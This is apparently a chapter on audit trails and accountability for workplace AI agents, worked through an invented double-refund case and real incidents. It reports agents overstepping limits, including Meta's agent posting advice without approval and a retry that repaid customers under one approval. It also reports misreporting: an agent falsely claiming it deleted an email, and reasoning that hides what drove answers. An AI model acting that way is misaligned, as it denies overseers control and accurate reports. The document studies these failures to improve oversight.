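Each scheduled task could list a current employee and an end date. When that person leaves or changes jobs, the software would pause the task and ask the agent's sponsor to take it over or cancel it. Pausing is the right default for payments, but a task that monitors security alerts should keep running for a few days while the sponsor decides.

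Suppose Ben had also told the agent to check every Friday for customers with the billing fault and refund them. If he left the company in March and the engineers reused the fault's code for a different problem in April, the agent would keep issuing refunds every Friday on the instructions of someone who no longer worked there.

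## What an audit trail must contain

Suppose a customer writes the next morning to say the company has refunded her $40 twice. An investigator opens the payment system and finds 680 refunds from the previous afternoon, all from the payment agent's service account. Ben, Ana and Chloe don't appear in the list. To find them, the investigator needs an audit trail, the stored records that let someone reconstruct a past action and its causes.

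### What the investigator asks

| Question | What the records need to contain |
|---|---|
| Who requested this? | The requester's account, the message that started the work and its time |
| What had the agent read? | Every message, file and note in the model's input, with its version |
| Which instruction did it follow? | All the instructions in the input, including conflicting ones, and the rules in force |
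| Whose access did it use? | The account that each system saw, and the permission that covered the action |
| Which agents took part? | Each agent, its model and settings, and the text of every handoff and report |
| Who approved what? | The approver, her decision, its time, and exactly what her screen showed |
| What changed? | Each action, its attempt number, its result, and the state beforehand |

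The list of what the agent had read lets the team distinguish two faults that look the same from outside. If the model's input included Ana's hold, the agent went ahead despite it, and the team should look at the agent's instructions. If the input didn't include it, the team should look at how the software fetches the channel's history. The record needs to include the version of each message the agent received, because Ana could later change "until Friday" to "until Monday", and a link to her message would then show words the agent never received.

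A log can show which instructions were in the model's input and what the agent did next, but an investigator has to infer which instruction the model followed. She also needs the model's version and the agent's settings on the day it acted. To find where a limit was lost between agents, as Li and Wang did in their bank cases, she needs the text of each handoff, not just a note that one took place.

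### A record for the second batch

Here is a short record of the payment agent sending the refunds a second time. The numbers and times are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | R-2071 |
| Requester | Ben, message M-88, 13:05 |
| First agent's input | M-71 (Ana, 11:05), M-88 (Ben, 13:05), order list L-9 |
| Agents | Channel agent, then payment agent (handoff H-2) |
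| Model and settings | Payment agent, settings version 12 |
| Access | Payment agent's service account, permission to issue refunds |
| Approval | A-15, Chloe, 13:12, already used for attempt 1 |
| Action | 340 refunds of $40, attempt 2, 13:20 |
| State before | All 340 orders already refunded once |
| Result | 340 refunds paid |
| Previous record | Hash of the record before this one |

Ordinary code has to fill in these fields. It only needs to list what went into the model's input, so it doesn't have to identify Ana's message as a hold.

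### Joining the records of three systems

The chat tool stores the messages. The agent platform, the software that runs the agents, stores their sessions and tool calls, and the payment system stores the orders. Each has its own numbering, so nothing in a refund order points to Ben's message unless someone builds the link:

1. When Ben's message arrives, ordinary code creates the number R-2071 and stores it with the message's own ID.
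2. The agent platform attaches R-2071 to every model call, tool call, handoff and approval request that follows.
3. The payment agent's software sends R-2071 with each refund order, and the payment system saves it in a reference field.
4. The investigator copies the number from any of the 680 refunds and searches for it in the other two systems.

The second batch keeps the request number and gets a new attempt number. If it got a new request number, the records would look as though someone had asked for the refunds twice, and people would suspect Ben first.

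Without a shared number, the investigator has to match records by time, amount and account. If a colleague had asked the same agent for 25 unrelated refunds that afternoon, the payment system would show 705 refunds from one account, and the investigator would have to guess who had requested each one. Timestamps are an unreliable guide even within one system. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, consecutive messages in a Claude Tag transcript can share a timestamp or have timestamps slightly out of order.

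OpenTelemetry, a common standard for linking such records, is an open format in which software from different makers can report what it did. It groups related operations into a trace. Each operation carries the trace's number, its own number, and usually the number of the operation that started it. In a trace of Ben's request, the second payment would point back to the first agent's retry, not to a new message from anyone.

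Anthropic supports OpenTelemetry in Claude Code and in Cowork, its agent for office work. Each Cowork event has an identifier that links it to the prompt that triggered it. Anthropic says the events also show whether the user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether it ran automatically under existing permissions. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, has a simpler feature that lets an administrator filter its log for events that followed from the same user action.

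A standard format helps only if every system in the chain passes the numbers on. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough to find slow software, but it may not include the record of a refund a customer complains about.

### The attribution gap

Claude Tag normally works in channels through service accounts, so a connected system's log shows the service account and not the person who made the request. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes this as a "clean audit" because actions appear under an account the security team already knows. This is an advantage over an agent that borrows an employee's login, but the investigator already knows that an agent issued the refunds and wants to find out who asked for them.

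On GitHub, Claude Tag narrows the gap by linking each pull request to the Slack thread it came from. For other connected services, Anthropic's documentation describes only the entry under the service account. There is no gap in a direct message, because Claude uses the person's own account and the result appears under her name. According to Anthropic, the same is true when a channel task uses a member's personal connectors.

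One log can name both the agent and the person. Docker, whose software runs agents in isolated sandboxes, lists the agent, a username, a session number and a decision such as "Allow" or "Approval required" for each event. The refunds company could do the same by adding Ben's name to every refund order. The software should take the name from the chat tool's own record of the message, because a model filling in the field might choose the wrong person in the thread. A delegation token could carry the name in a form that the payment system can verify.

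A record that names one person can still be incomplete when several people share a thread. If Ben asks for the refunds and a colleague replies that the March customers should get one too, both of them shaped the payment. Pluto Security, which sells workplace security software, tested Claude Tag in July and published one of its network records. The record contains a link to the thread and a list of participants' Slack IDs, though only one person was on the list in that test. If several people were in the thread, such a list might show who took part but not whose message led to the request.

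Software accounts can also look like people in an audit log. In an example event from Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*, an app creates a channel, and the log lists the actor as a "user" with a name and a bot's email address. The details of the app appear only further down the record.

### What current products record

Anthropic has described Claude Tag's records inconsistently. *What is Claude Tag?*, a help page from June, described an audit view with "every scheduled and one-time task". In July, *Review what Claude Tag has done* described a narrower page that covered scheduled routines, memory files and, for some customers, network requests. It said there was "no per-action log of every task and who asked", and that statement was still in the documentation in early December.

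The fullest record is the session transcript, which companies on the Enterprise plan can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API. The transcript contains the messages Claude received, its answers, and its tool calls with their results. It also shows who sent each message, where the system can identify the person.

An investigator could still miss the refund there. She wouldn't find it by filtering the sessions by Ben's user ID, because a session that starts with a mention in a channel belongs to the agent, and the filter leaves out agents' sessions. The field for the person who started a session can also be empty. Unless she asks for more, she sees only the first 10,000 bytes of a tool input. If each order in the list took 40 bytes, the 340 orders would need 13,600 bytes, and she would see only the first 250.

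Pluto claims that Claude Tag's records have several gaps, and Anthropic's documentation supports some of these claims. Pluto had Claude create an issue on GitHub and found no matching entry in the export of network events. Anthropic's July page confirms that the export left out traffic to code repositories and through the Model Context Protocol. In the December version, Anthropic warns more broadly that the export is "best effort" and that a request can go through without leaving an entry. Both times, Anthropic refers investigators to the connected service's own log, where the attribution gap recurs.

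Pluto's report that the details of a scheduled routine didn't show who had created it also conflicts with the documentation, where Anthropic has stated since July that they do. Pluto may have seen an earlier version or missed the line. An administrator can check this in her own workspace by opening the details dialog.

Slack's audit log, also for Enterprise customers, records who did what to which object, but not message text. When Slackbot acts for a user, the event includes the agent's name and the channel, message and thread behind the action, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*. These details give an investigator nearly everything needed to trace the action to the request. Slack also logs when an outside AI app uses its tools to read a channel or send a message for a user. Elastic's *Slack Integration* shows that these events include the arguments the app passed. One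 event type marks a Slackbot edit to a shared document that skipped the normal approval preview.

These events cover what happens inside Slack. For developers who build their own agents, Slack's *Governance and trust* recommends logging the channels an agent accessed, its actions, the person who triggered the request and the model. Its suggested measurements for each response include the number of retries and an error type such as "timeout". Those two measurements would have shown most of what happened in the double payment. Neither set includes the approver, the text of a handoff, or the account whose access the agent used.

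Microsoft automatically logs exchanges with its Copilot assistants once a company has turned on auditing. A record can contain the user, the agent and its version, the model, and the files, emails or messages that Copilot opened. It can also flag a suspected planted instruction in one of those items. It includes ID numbers for the prompt and the answer, but not their text. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit log likewise gives the transcript's ID number but not its text, though a separate Microsoft tool tries to retrieve it.

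Microsoft's sign-in logs cover agents, and Microsoft has added a filter that shows only their entries. But Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts don't recognise the new agent types. A company could therefore store the right entries without anyone ever seeing them.

Outsiders have also found omissions in Microsoft's logs. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked agents as an administrator and then searched the log. He found entries for other agents he had blocked, but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when he had blocked them. According to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, Zack Korman found a way to make Copilot use a file without the file's name appearing in the log. Microsoft later fixed this.

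All these tests checked whether a particular event or detail appeared in a log. None measured whether an investigator could trace a wrong payment back to the people and messages behind it, or how long that would take. The transcripts that Luthra and colleagues studied showed who had helped correct each error, but nobody had to match the transcripts against another system's records.

### Asking the agent

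If asked why it paid during a hold, the agent might reply that it took the hold to cover ordinary refunds, not corrections of a billing fault. That sounds reasonable, but the agent could give the same answer even if Ana's message had not been in its input when it acted.

A language model doesn't keep a log of the computation behind an earlier action. When someone later asks about the action, the model writes a plausible explanation from the text it has then, which may be only the thread and a few notes. It can also get plain facts wrong, as Ash did when it claimed to have deleted the secret email.

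Reasoning that a model writes out before it acts isn't fully reliable either. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models often followed this pattern and answered wrongly, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it. Those models are old, and a quiz is unlike office work, but the experiment shows that a model can give convincing reasons that didn't determine its answer. Anthropic leaves Claude's reasoning out of the transcripts.

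The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. The investigator can check whether Ana's message was in the input. If it was, and the company has kept the input and can still run the same model, the investigator can disable payments and rerun the case several times with the message and several times without it. If the agent tries to pay just as often either way, the message probably made no difference to its decision, whatever the agent now claims.

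### Making tampering visible

People who expect to be blamed for the double refund may want to change the records. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones.

Hash links, which also connect signed delegation tokens, add a check that works even if someone finds a way around this rule. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

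Here $r_i$ is the record with number $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means "joined to". Suppose Chloe's approval is record 57 and somebody changes its time. The record no longer matches $h_{57}$. If they recalculate $h_{57}$, then $h_{58}$ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash or delete the last hundred records. The company therefore has to send the latest hash at regular intervals to somewhere this person can't alter it, such as to an outside auditor. Like a signature, the links can't show that a record was true or that the software logged everything. If the payment agent wrote its own entries, a false one would still pass the hash checks.

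An audit trail must also record deletions. When somebody deletes a channel in Slack, Claude Tag's transcripts for that channel are deleted too. Anthropic's audit log doesn't record deletions that start in Slack, so an investigator would have to check Slack's audit log, which records channel deletions. Anthropic's log also doesn't show sessions that an automatic retention setting has deleted. A missing transcript could therefore mean that somebody destroyed evidence or that a retention setting deleted it on schedule.

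### Employees' conversations in the log

A complete record of a shared channel also includes what its members said to one another. Claude Tag's transcripts contain messages from other people in the conversation, including guests. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from transcripts that already contain it. This helps an investigator, because Ben can't erase his request, but it also preserves remarks people regret making, such as a comment about a colleague's illness.

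Some of the Google employees whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed had already moved sensitive conversations away from the agent. If more thorough logging leads more employees to do the same, the company's records will be detailed but will leave out important conversations.

Companies can keep the logs but limit who reads them, and record each time someone does. Only Owners of the Claude organisation can open Claude Tag's Activity page. Slack logs searches of its audit log, and Anthropic logs access to an export of Claude Code's network activity. These measures should deter casual snooping, but they do less for employees who worry about managers and administrators with legitimate access. Someone with the right key can list Claude Tag sessions, and the list covers the whole organisation by default.

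Shorter retention also helps, but it can leave investigators without records they need. Claude Tag's transcripts have no default time limit, but an Owner on the Enterprise plan can have sessions deleted after 30 days or more without activity. The setting applies to every channel and person. Thirty days would be enough for the customer who complained the next morning, but not for one who checks her statements every three months. Some other records are kept much longer, including Anthropic's feed of account activity, which it keeps for six years regardless of the period a customer sets, and Microsoft's records of other companies' AI apps, which it keeps for 180 days. The law may also require a company to keep some records for a minimum period.

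A third possibility is to record actions without the full text of messages, as Microsoft's audit log does. Such a log would show that Ben's message led to 340 refunds and that Ana's message was in the agent's input. But if Ana's message has since disappeared from the channel, the investigator can't tell whether it asked for a hold or was about something unrelated. The log could also store a hash of each message, so that if Ana still has a copy, the investigator can check that she hasn't altered it. The software should add a secret random value to each message before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the log could hash guesses such as "approved" and look for a match.

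For the double refund, the investigator needs the wording of Ana's hold, Ben's request, the agents' briefs and reports, and the summary that Chloe read, but not the rest of the afternoon's chat. A sensible arrangement would keep the action records for years, keep the text that led to payments and other serious actions for several months, and delete everything else within weeks. The saved text would have to include everything in the agent's input, not only the messages that look like instructions. Ana was writing to her colleagues, so a filter that kept only instructions could easily have deleted her message.

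### Reconstructing the refund

With good records, the investigator can start from the customer's order. Its two refunds have the same request number and different attempt numbers. A search for R-2071, together with the messages listed in the first agent's input, produces this sequence:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Chat tool | Ana writes that refunds are on hold until Friday |
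| 13:05 | Chat tool | Ben asks for refunds for the customers hit by the billing fault |
| 13:06 | Agent platform | The first agent fetches the channel's history, including Ana's message |
| 13:08 | Agent platform | The first agent hands over 340 refunds in a brief that leaves out the hold |
| 13:09 | Agent platform | Chloe receives a one-sentence summary |
| 13:12 | Agent platform | Chloe approves |
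| 13:13 | Payment system | The payment agent's account issues 340 refunds, attempt 1 |
| 13:18 | Agent platform | The payment agent reaches its time limit without reporting |
| 13:19 | Agent platform | The first agent sends the task again under the same approval |
| 13:20 | Payment system | The payment agent's account issues 340 refunds, attempt 2 |
| 13:22 | Chat tool | The first agent posts that 340 refunds have gone out |

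Ben asked for the refunds only once. The first agent had Ana's hold in its input, but the payment agent never received it. Both batches used the payment agent's own access and relied on a single approval from Chloe. Half of the $27,200 the company paid out was a duplicate, and the rest should have waited until at least Friday.

The investigator can't determine from the records why the first agent left out the hold, or whether Chloe would have refused if she had seen it.

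## Who in the organisation answers for an agent's action

The investigator now knows what each person did and when. The company's directors will also want to know who should explain the $27,200 to them and who should put it right, which the audit trail doesn't show.

At least six parties could be answerable for the agent's action. Ben made the request, Chloe approved it, and Dev owns the agent. Dev also administers the channel, though in a larger company that could be someone in another department. The agent may also have a sponsor. The managers who ordered the deployment and the supplier that sold the agent are candidates too, though they are further removed from the action.

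Three questions help to compare them:

- Did they know what the agent was about to do, or could they reasonably have found out?
- Could they have prevented it, with the time and controls they had?
- Was it their job?

The first two tests are old, since people have long accepted ignorance and compulsion as excuses. The third matters because many people in a channel can have knowledge and control. Any of the 12 members might have remembered the hold and objected, which would have helped, but the company can't reasonably make all 12 answer for somebody else's work.

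Someone who gets three yeses clearly has something to answer for. After an agent's mistake, there may be no such person.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

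Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether her acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. She isn't excused just because somebody else would have done the same. Thompson rejected two common alternatives. One makes the person at the top answer for everything, even decisions she knew nothing about, and excuses everyone below her. The other holds the whole group responsible, which treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through.

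When an agent is shared, more people contribute to each action, and some of them did their part months earlier. Dev chose the settings long before Ben typed his request, and the supplier's engineers may never have heard of the refunds company.

The best reply to the problem is that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. If three people could each have stopped a payment and each had a duty to, all three can be fully responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Maximilian Kiener even worries about "responsibility abundance", in which there are too many possible culprits to settle on one.

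This reply works when somebody failed at her job, but less well when everyone did a passable job and the loss came from how the jobs fitted together. Chloe's approval matched the summary she received, and retrying after a timeout is sensible, yet the combination led the refunds company to pay 340 people twice. In a 2014 article, Thompson suggested making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation as well as for their own decisions in it. The company would then need to make someone responsible for checking what can happen between an approval and a payment.

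### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible, however carefully we look. His argument has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. A learning machine develops its behaviour from experience, beyond what its makers wrote into it.
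3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict, even in principle, how it will behave in every new situation.
4. So neither of them is responsible for that behaviour, and the machine can't be responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. He wrote before modern language models, and an agent in a channel doesn't usually retrain its model as it works. But a model update or a new note in its memory can change what it does, so the third step still partly applies.

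Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics, disputed the conclusion in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on people's choices about who answers for a technology, not on how complex the technology is. A company that deploys an agent it can't fully predict usually knows that it can't, and can decide beforehand who will answer for surprises.

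This view applies differently to the two mistakes in the refunds channel. There is no gap in responsibility for the duplicate payments, because engineers have known for decades that a retry after a timeout can repeat a payment. Nobody could have predicted that the first agent would leave Ana's hold out of that brief, but anyone who had looked into handoffs would have known that agents sometimes fail to pass on limits. So even if nobody can answer for that omission, someone can answer for running the agent without a safeguard.

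Johnson's reply is mostly convincing for workplace agents but weaker on blame. If an agent fails in a way nobody had seen before, a company can still require a named person to explain the failure and can compensate the customers itself, but it would be unfair to treat that person as careless.

Responsibility for AI is often unassigned. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana in which a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. It also cites a Wharton business school survey in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Both surveys cover AI in general, and a company could have a clear owner for each agent without having a chief AI officer.

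### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, while the technology and the organisation behind it come out relatively undamaged. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, though in Elish's account the person protects the system.

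One of Elish's cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the state of the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was wrong.

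Chloe is in a similar position. The audit trail records her name, her decision and the minute she made it, but not the meeting where managers decided how much testing the agent needed, so she is much easier to identify than they are.

Nyilasy and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in four experiments with about 1,800 responses in all. Participants read about or imagined a two-member bank team that made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants in a discriminatory way. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people. The scenarios did not indicate which member was at fault.

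People held the human member of a two-member team more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. In the first experiment, participants who imagined themselves on the team assigned themselves 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility when working with an AI and 40.8 when working with a person. In a later experiment, where participants judged somebody else, the scores were 64.1 and 55.1. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, which seemed to explain the difference. The scenarios were imaginary and all about bank loans, and the researchers didn't preregister the studies. Because the teams with an AI included only one human, the experiments also can't show how much people would blame absent managers or suppliers.

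The main objection to Elish's idea is that operators sometimes make inexcusable mistakes, and the idea can be used to excuse them. It describes *misplaced* blame, so someone has to work out how much control the operator had before applying it. Chloe could have asked how many customers would get refunds and how much the refunds would cost. She bears some responsibility for not asking, even if she had read many such summaries that day. But her approval doesn't explain the second payment, because nobody showed her that payment.

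### Owners and sponsors

If accountability gaps come from poorly assigned responsibility, a company can try to close them by naming who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Microsoft does this in Entra Agent ID, its directory service for agents, which separates technical control from business accountability.

Owners are usually developers or IT staff, and an agent can exist without one, but every agent identity must be created with at least one sponsor. The sponsor decides whether the business still needs the agent, justifies its requests for access, and helps judge during a security incident whether its behaviour was expected. A sponsor can't change the agent's technical settings but can disable or delete the agent, and an owner can reverse the deletion.

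The separation is sensible because Dev may know how the agent connects to the payment system, while only the head of support may know whether support still needs it. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) similarly recommends a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, along with a register of agents and a way to shut each one down. The paper presents no new data, so it doesn't show that the arrangement prevents mistakes.

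Microsoft's system also has sponsors with less power. Someone who sponsors only an agent's user account, which has a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart, can request access for it but can't change it. An agent's manager can see the agent listed among her reports and request access for its account. She can't modify or delete the agent, though a colleague looking at the chart would probably assume she could stop it.

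Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China is inconsistent about whether sponsors of an agent identity can re-enable it. One passage says only owners can, while another includes enabling among the sponsor's powers. A company should test this before an emergency.

#### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft says sponsorship should be maintained so that somebody takes over when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. Its description of the roles doesn't specify who the successor should be, how soon they should take over, or whether the agent should keep working in the meantime, so a company needs its own rule.

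A group can be the sponsor, so that the agent still has one when a member leaves. Some of the groups Microsoft allows have membership that updates automatically when details such as people's department change. But every member of the group has the sponsor's rights, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including as many as five groups. The problem of many hands returns if 30 people in customer support sponsor the refunds agent, because each of them can reasonably assume that another is watching it.

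A safer arrangement would be one named sponsor with one named deputy. If the sponsor resigned, the deputy would take over until somebody accepted the job permanently. The company should explicitly ask the new sponsor to accept the role, since someone who inherits an agent through an automatic update may not know it exists.

#### When the creator becomes the sponsor

When a user creates an agent through an application and nobody specifies a sponsor, Microsoft's system makes that user the sponsor. Users with an Agent ID administrator role are exempt, so that they don't become responsible for large numbers of agents. If software creates an agent without a user, the software has to specify a sponsor.

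The default fills the field even if nobody has decided who should answer for the agent. Suppose a junior developer builds the refunds agent in an afternoon to see whether it works, and the support team starts using it. She is now the sponsor of an agent that handles thousands of dollars. She didn't choose its business purpose, has no authority over refunds, and may not know that she is the sponsor. If she also owns the agent, she judges whether something she built is still needed.

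Microsoft notes that creators often sponsor unpublished agents, while sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. A company using an agent could make this change of sponsor a condition of publication. Someone from support would have to agree to be the sponsor and confirm what they were answering for before anyone added the agent to a channel.

### What managers did with an "AI employee"

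Some companies go further and give an agent a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Fortune reported in May 2026 that more than 20% of the managers in a study had agents on their company's chart. The figure comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Boston University researcher and three colleagues at an institute run by the consulting firm BCG.

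In a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate. The respondents came from a commercial network of experts, so these figures don't represent all companies. The figures also describe what the companies had done, not whether the respondents themselves had put an agent on a chart.

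In a randomised experiment in January 2026, the researchers then gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers got budget documents and HR managers got job descriptions. Everyone in a field saw the same documents but read one of three accounts of who had drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human who reported to them. The final sample was 813 people.

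Across the whole sample, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose companies already had agents on their organisation charts. The table shows approximate results for that group, which add the study's estimated effects to the averages for the AI-tool condition.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
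| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Share of accountability the manager accepted | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Share of accountability given to the AI system | 19% | 27% | About 0% |

The accuracy score is the same $F_1$ measure that Yang and colleagues used for choosing requests. Here it falls when a reviewer misses errors or flags correct text. The drop from 0.44 to 0.37 is about 16%. According to BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), managers identified 18% fewer errors. That is consistent with the draft if it refers only to the share of errors caught, which fell from roughly 39% to 32%. The summary omits that the effect was confined to companies with agents on their charts.

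The managers who missed more errors also asked for a second review more often. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The requests can also be interpreted more favourably. The study paid managers for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised unnecessary requests. By this measure, the AI-employee label led managers in the affected group to decide correctly whether to request a review about 17 percentage points more often. In a company, these requests help only if the next reviewer reads more carefully.

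#### How strong the evidence is

The affected group was small. If it made up 23% of the final sample, it had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. The differences in accuracy and requests for review between the two kinds of company were statistically significant, but the differences in accountability were only marginally significant. The trial's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the main outcomes without mentioning organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had planned this comparison.

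Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, and those that had done so tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI didn't produce the same pattern, but other differences between the companies could still explain it.

The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it themselves. ALEX-3, by contrast, had been on the team for six months. A manager might check a new tool more carefully than an established one, regardless of the label. The experiment shows the effect of the whole description, so the word "employee" may not be what made the difference.

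These results seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a person. The two studies agree better for managers whose companies had no agents on their charts. Those managers accepted about 62% of the accountability with the AI employee and 56% with the human one. Managers whose companies had agents on their charts accepted 42% with the AI employee and 57% with the human one. People may hold themselves responsible for an AI until their employer gives it a formal job. This explanation is speculative, partly because managers couldn't assign responsibility to Alex separately and presumably counted him as part of "my team".

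### Tool or teammate

Framing an agent as a tool encourages people to treat its output as their own work. Wiles compares the agent to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds an error in her spreadsheet thinks she made a mistake, but if she called the spreadsheet Steve, she might eventually decide that Steve made it. The tool framing has a weakness in a shared channel because it assumes that somebody is using the tool. When an agent starts a task on a schedule and passes it to another agent, perhaps no one will think of the result as their own.

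In the experiment, managers in companies with agents on their organisation charts reviewed the AI employee's drafts less accurately than the human's, even though calling an agent a teammate suggests that it has its own job and should be supervised like a colleague. The introduction to a repost of O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of AI employees as "not monitored like human subordinates". Managers at these companies were also more likely to say they reviewed AI-generated content thoroughly (66% against 59%), so asking people how carefully they supervise an agent is a poor substitute for testing them.

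Some writers still want companies to manage agents more like employees. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. These are good practices, and the experiment isn't evidence against them, because ALEX-3 had a reporting line but no evaluations or rules for review. A company could adopt all of Fuller's practices and still describe the agent as software.

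Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that a single label is too crude. They describe five ways people see an agent, each with a different style of supervision:

- People check a **tool's** output themselves and use it for narrow tasks.
- They inspect an **intern's** work closely and give it more responsibility gradually.
- They set a **service provider's** goals and limits but may see little of how it works.
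- They collaborate with a **teammate** and may wrongly assume that it shares their background knowledge.
- They consult an **expert** and may defer to it too readily.

Ferrazzi and Smith say the right model depends on the task and that the person remains accountable in all five. Their article is a commentary, and they did not measure how people supervise under each model. It does help explain why oversight is awkward in a shared channel, where people may see the same agent differently. Ben might treat the refunds agent as a service provider, while Chloe treats it as an expert on which customers qualify and Dev treats it as a tool he configured. Each would then expect someone else to check its work.

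Whatever a team calls the agent, it can avoid this by writing down who checks what. For the refunds, Ben could confirm the list of customers, Ana could confirm that no hold applied, and Dev could confirm that the payment software rejected duplicates.

### The agent that answered on Meta's forum

In March 2026, The Information reported a security incident at Meta, citing internal messages and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

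After a Meta employee followed an AI agent's advice, sensitive company and user data were accessible for nearly two hours to employees who weren't authorised to see them, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Meta also said in its internal report that other technical failures had made the exposure worse, according to The News International's *Meta AI breach*.

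Meta confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder reported that the company had found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. In a statement to The Verge, reported in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, spokesperson Tracy Clayton said a disclaimer had identified the author as a bot and the employee had known this. She said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and the incident wouldn't have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

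The answers to the three questions are less clear here. The engineer who started the agent had asked for an analysis and, according to the published account, hadn't approved a post. Whether the engineer could have prevented the post depends on the tool's controls. Supervising the agent was plausibly part of the engineer's job, but a person can't review an answer beforehand if the agent publishes it without waiting.

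**The employee who followed the advice** knew that it came from a bot, according to Meta, and could have checked it before acting. Making safe changes to company systems was presumably part of this person's job. That makes a fairly strong case for holding the employee accountable, though the employee may not have known that no engineer had approved the answer. On an internal forum, a reply from a colleague's agent can look like one the colleague endorses.

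**The people who built and configured the agent** could have required approval before it posted, and this was presumably their job. They could have foreseen that an agent able to post might post something wrong, even if not this particular answer. **The people responsible for the data systems** also have something to explain, because one employee's mistake shouldn't expose sensitive data for two hours. The reports don't identify the managers who approved the deployment or describe what they knew. Since the tool was in-house, Meta was also its supplier.

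Clayton's statement fits Elish's description quite well. It names the human closest to the damage and leaves out the developers, the missing approval and the other technical failures. Her remark that the agent only provided a response is also beside the point, because the agent posted that response without approval. But the employee wasn't merely a crumple zone, because they could have checked the advice. Meta could have said both that the employee should have checked the advice and that its own tool shouldn't have posted it.

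### Who answers for the refunds

Suppose the company has named the head of customer support as the sponsor of the agent in the refunds channel. She works in another office and isn't a member of the channel. The table applies the three questions to the payment made during the hold and to the duplicate payment.

| Candidate | Did they know? | Could they have prevented it? | Was it their job? |
|---|---|---|---|
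| Ben, requester | He could have read Ana's hold. He knew nothing of the retry. | He could have waited. He couldn't have stopped the duplicates. | Yes, to make a proper request |
| Chloe, approver | Her summary mentioned neither problem. | She could have questioned the first payment. She never saw the second. | Yes, to check what she approved |
| Dev, owner and channel administrator | Not that day, but he could have tested a timeout beforehand. | Yes, both, with better settings | Yes for the software, no for refund policy |
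| Head of support, sponsor | No | Only by demanding safeguards before launch | Yes, to decide whether the agent was fit for use |
| Managers who ordered deployment | No, but they could have asked what tests Dev had run. | Yes, by allowing time for tests | Yes, to decide on the launch and its budget |
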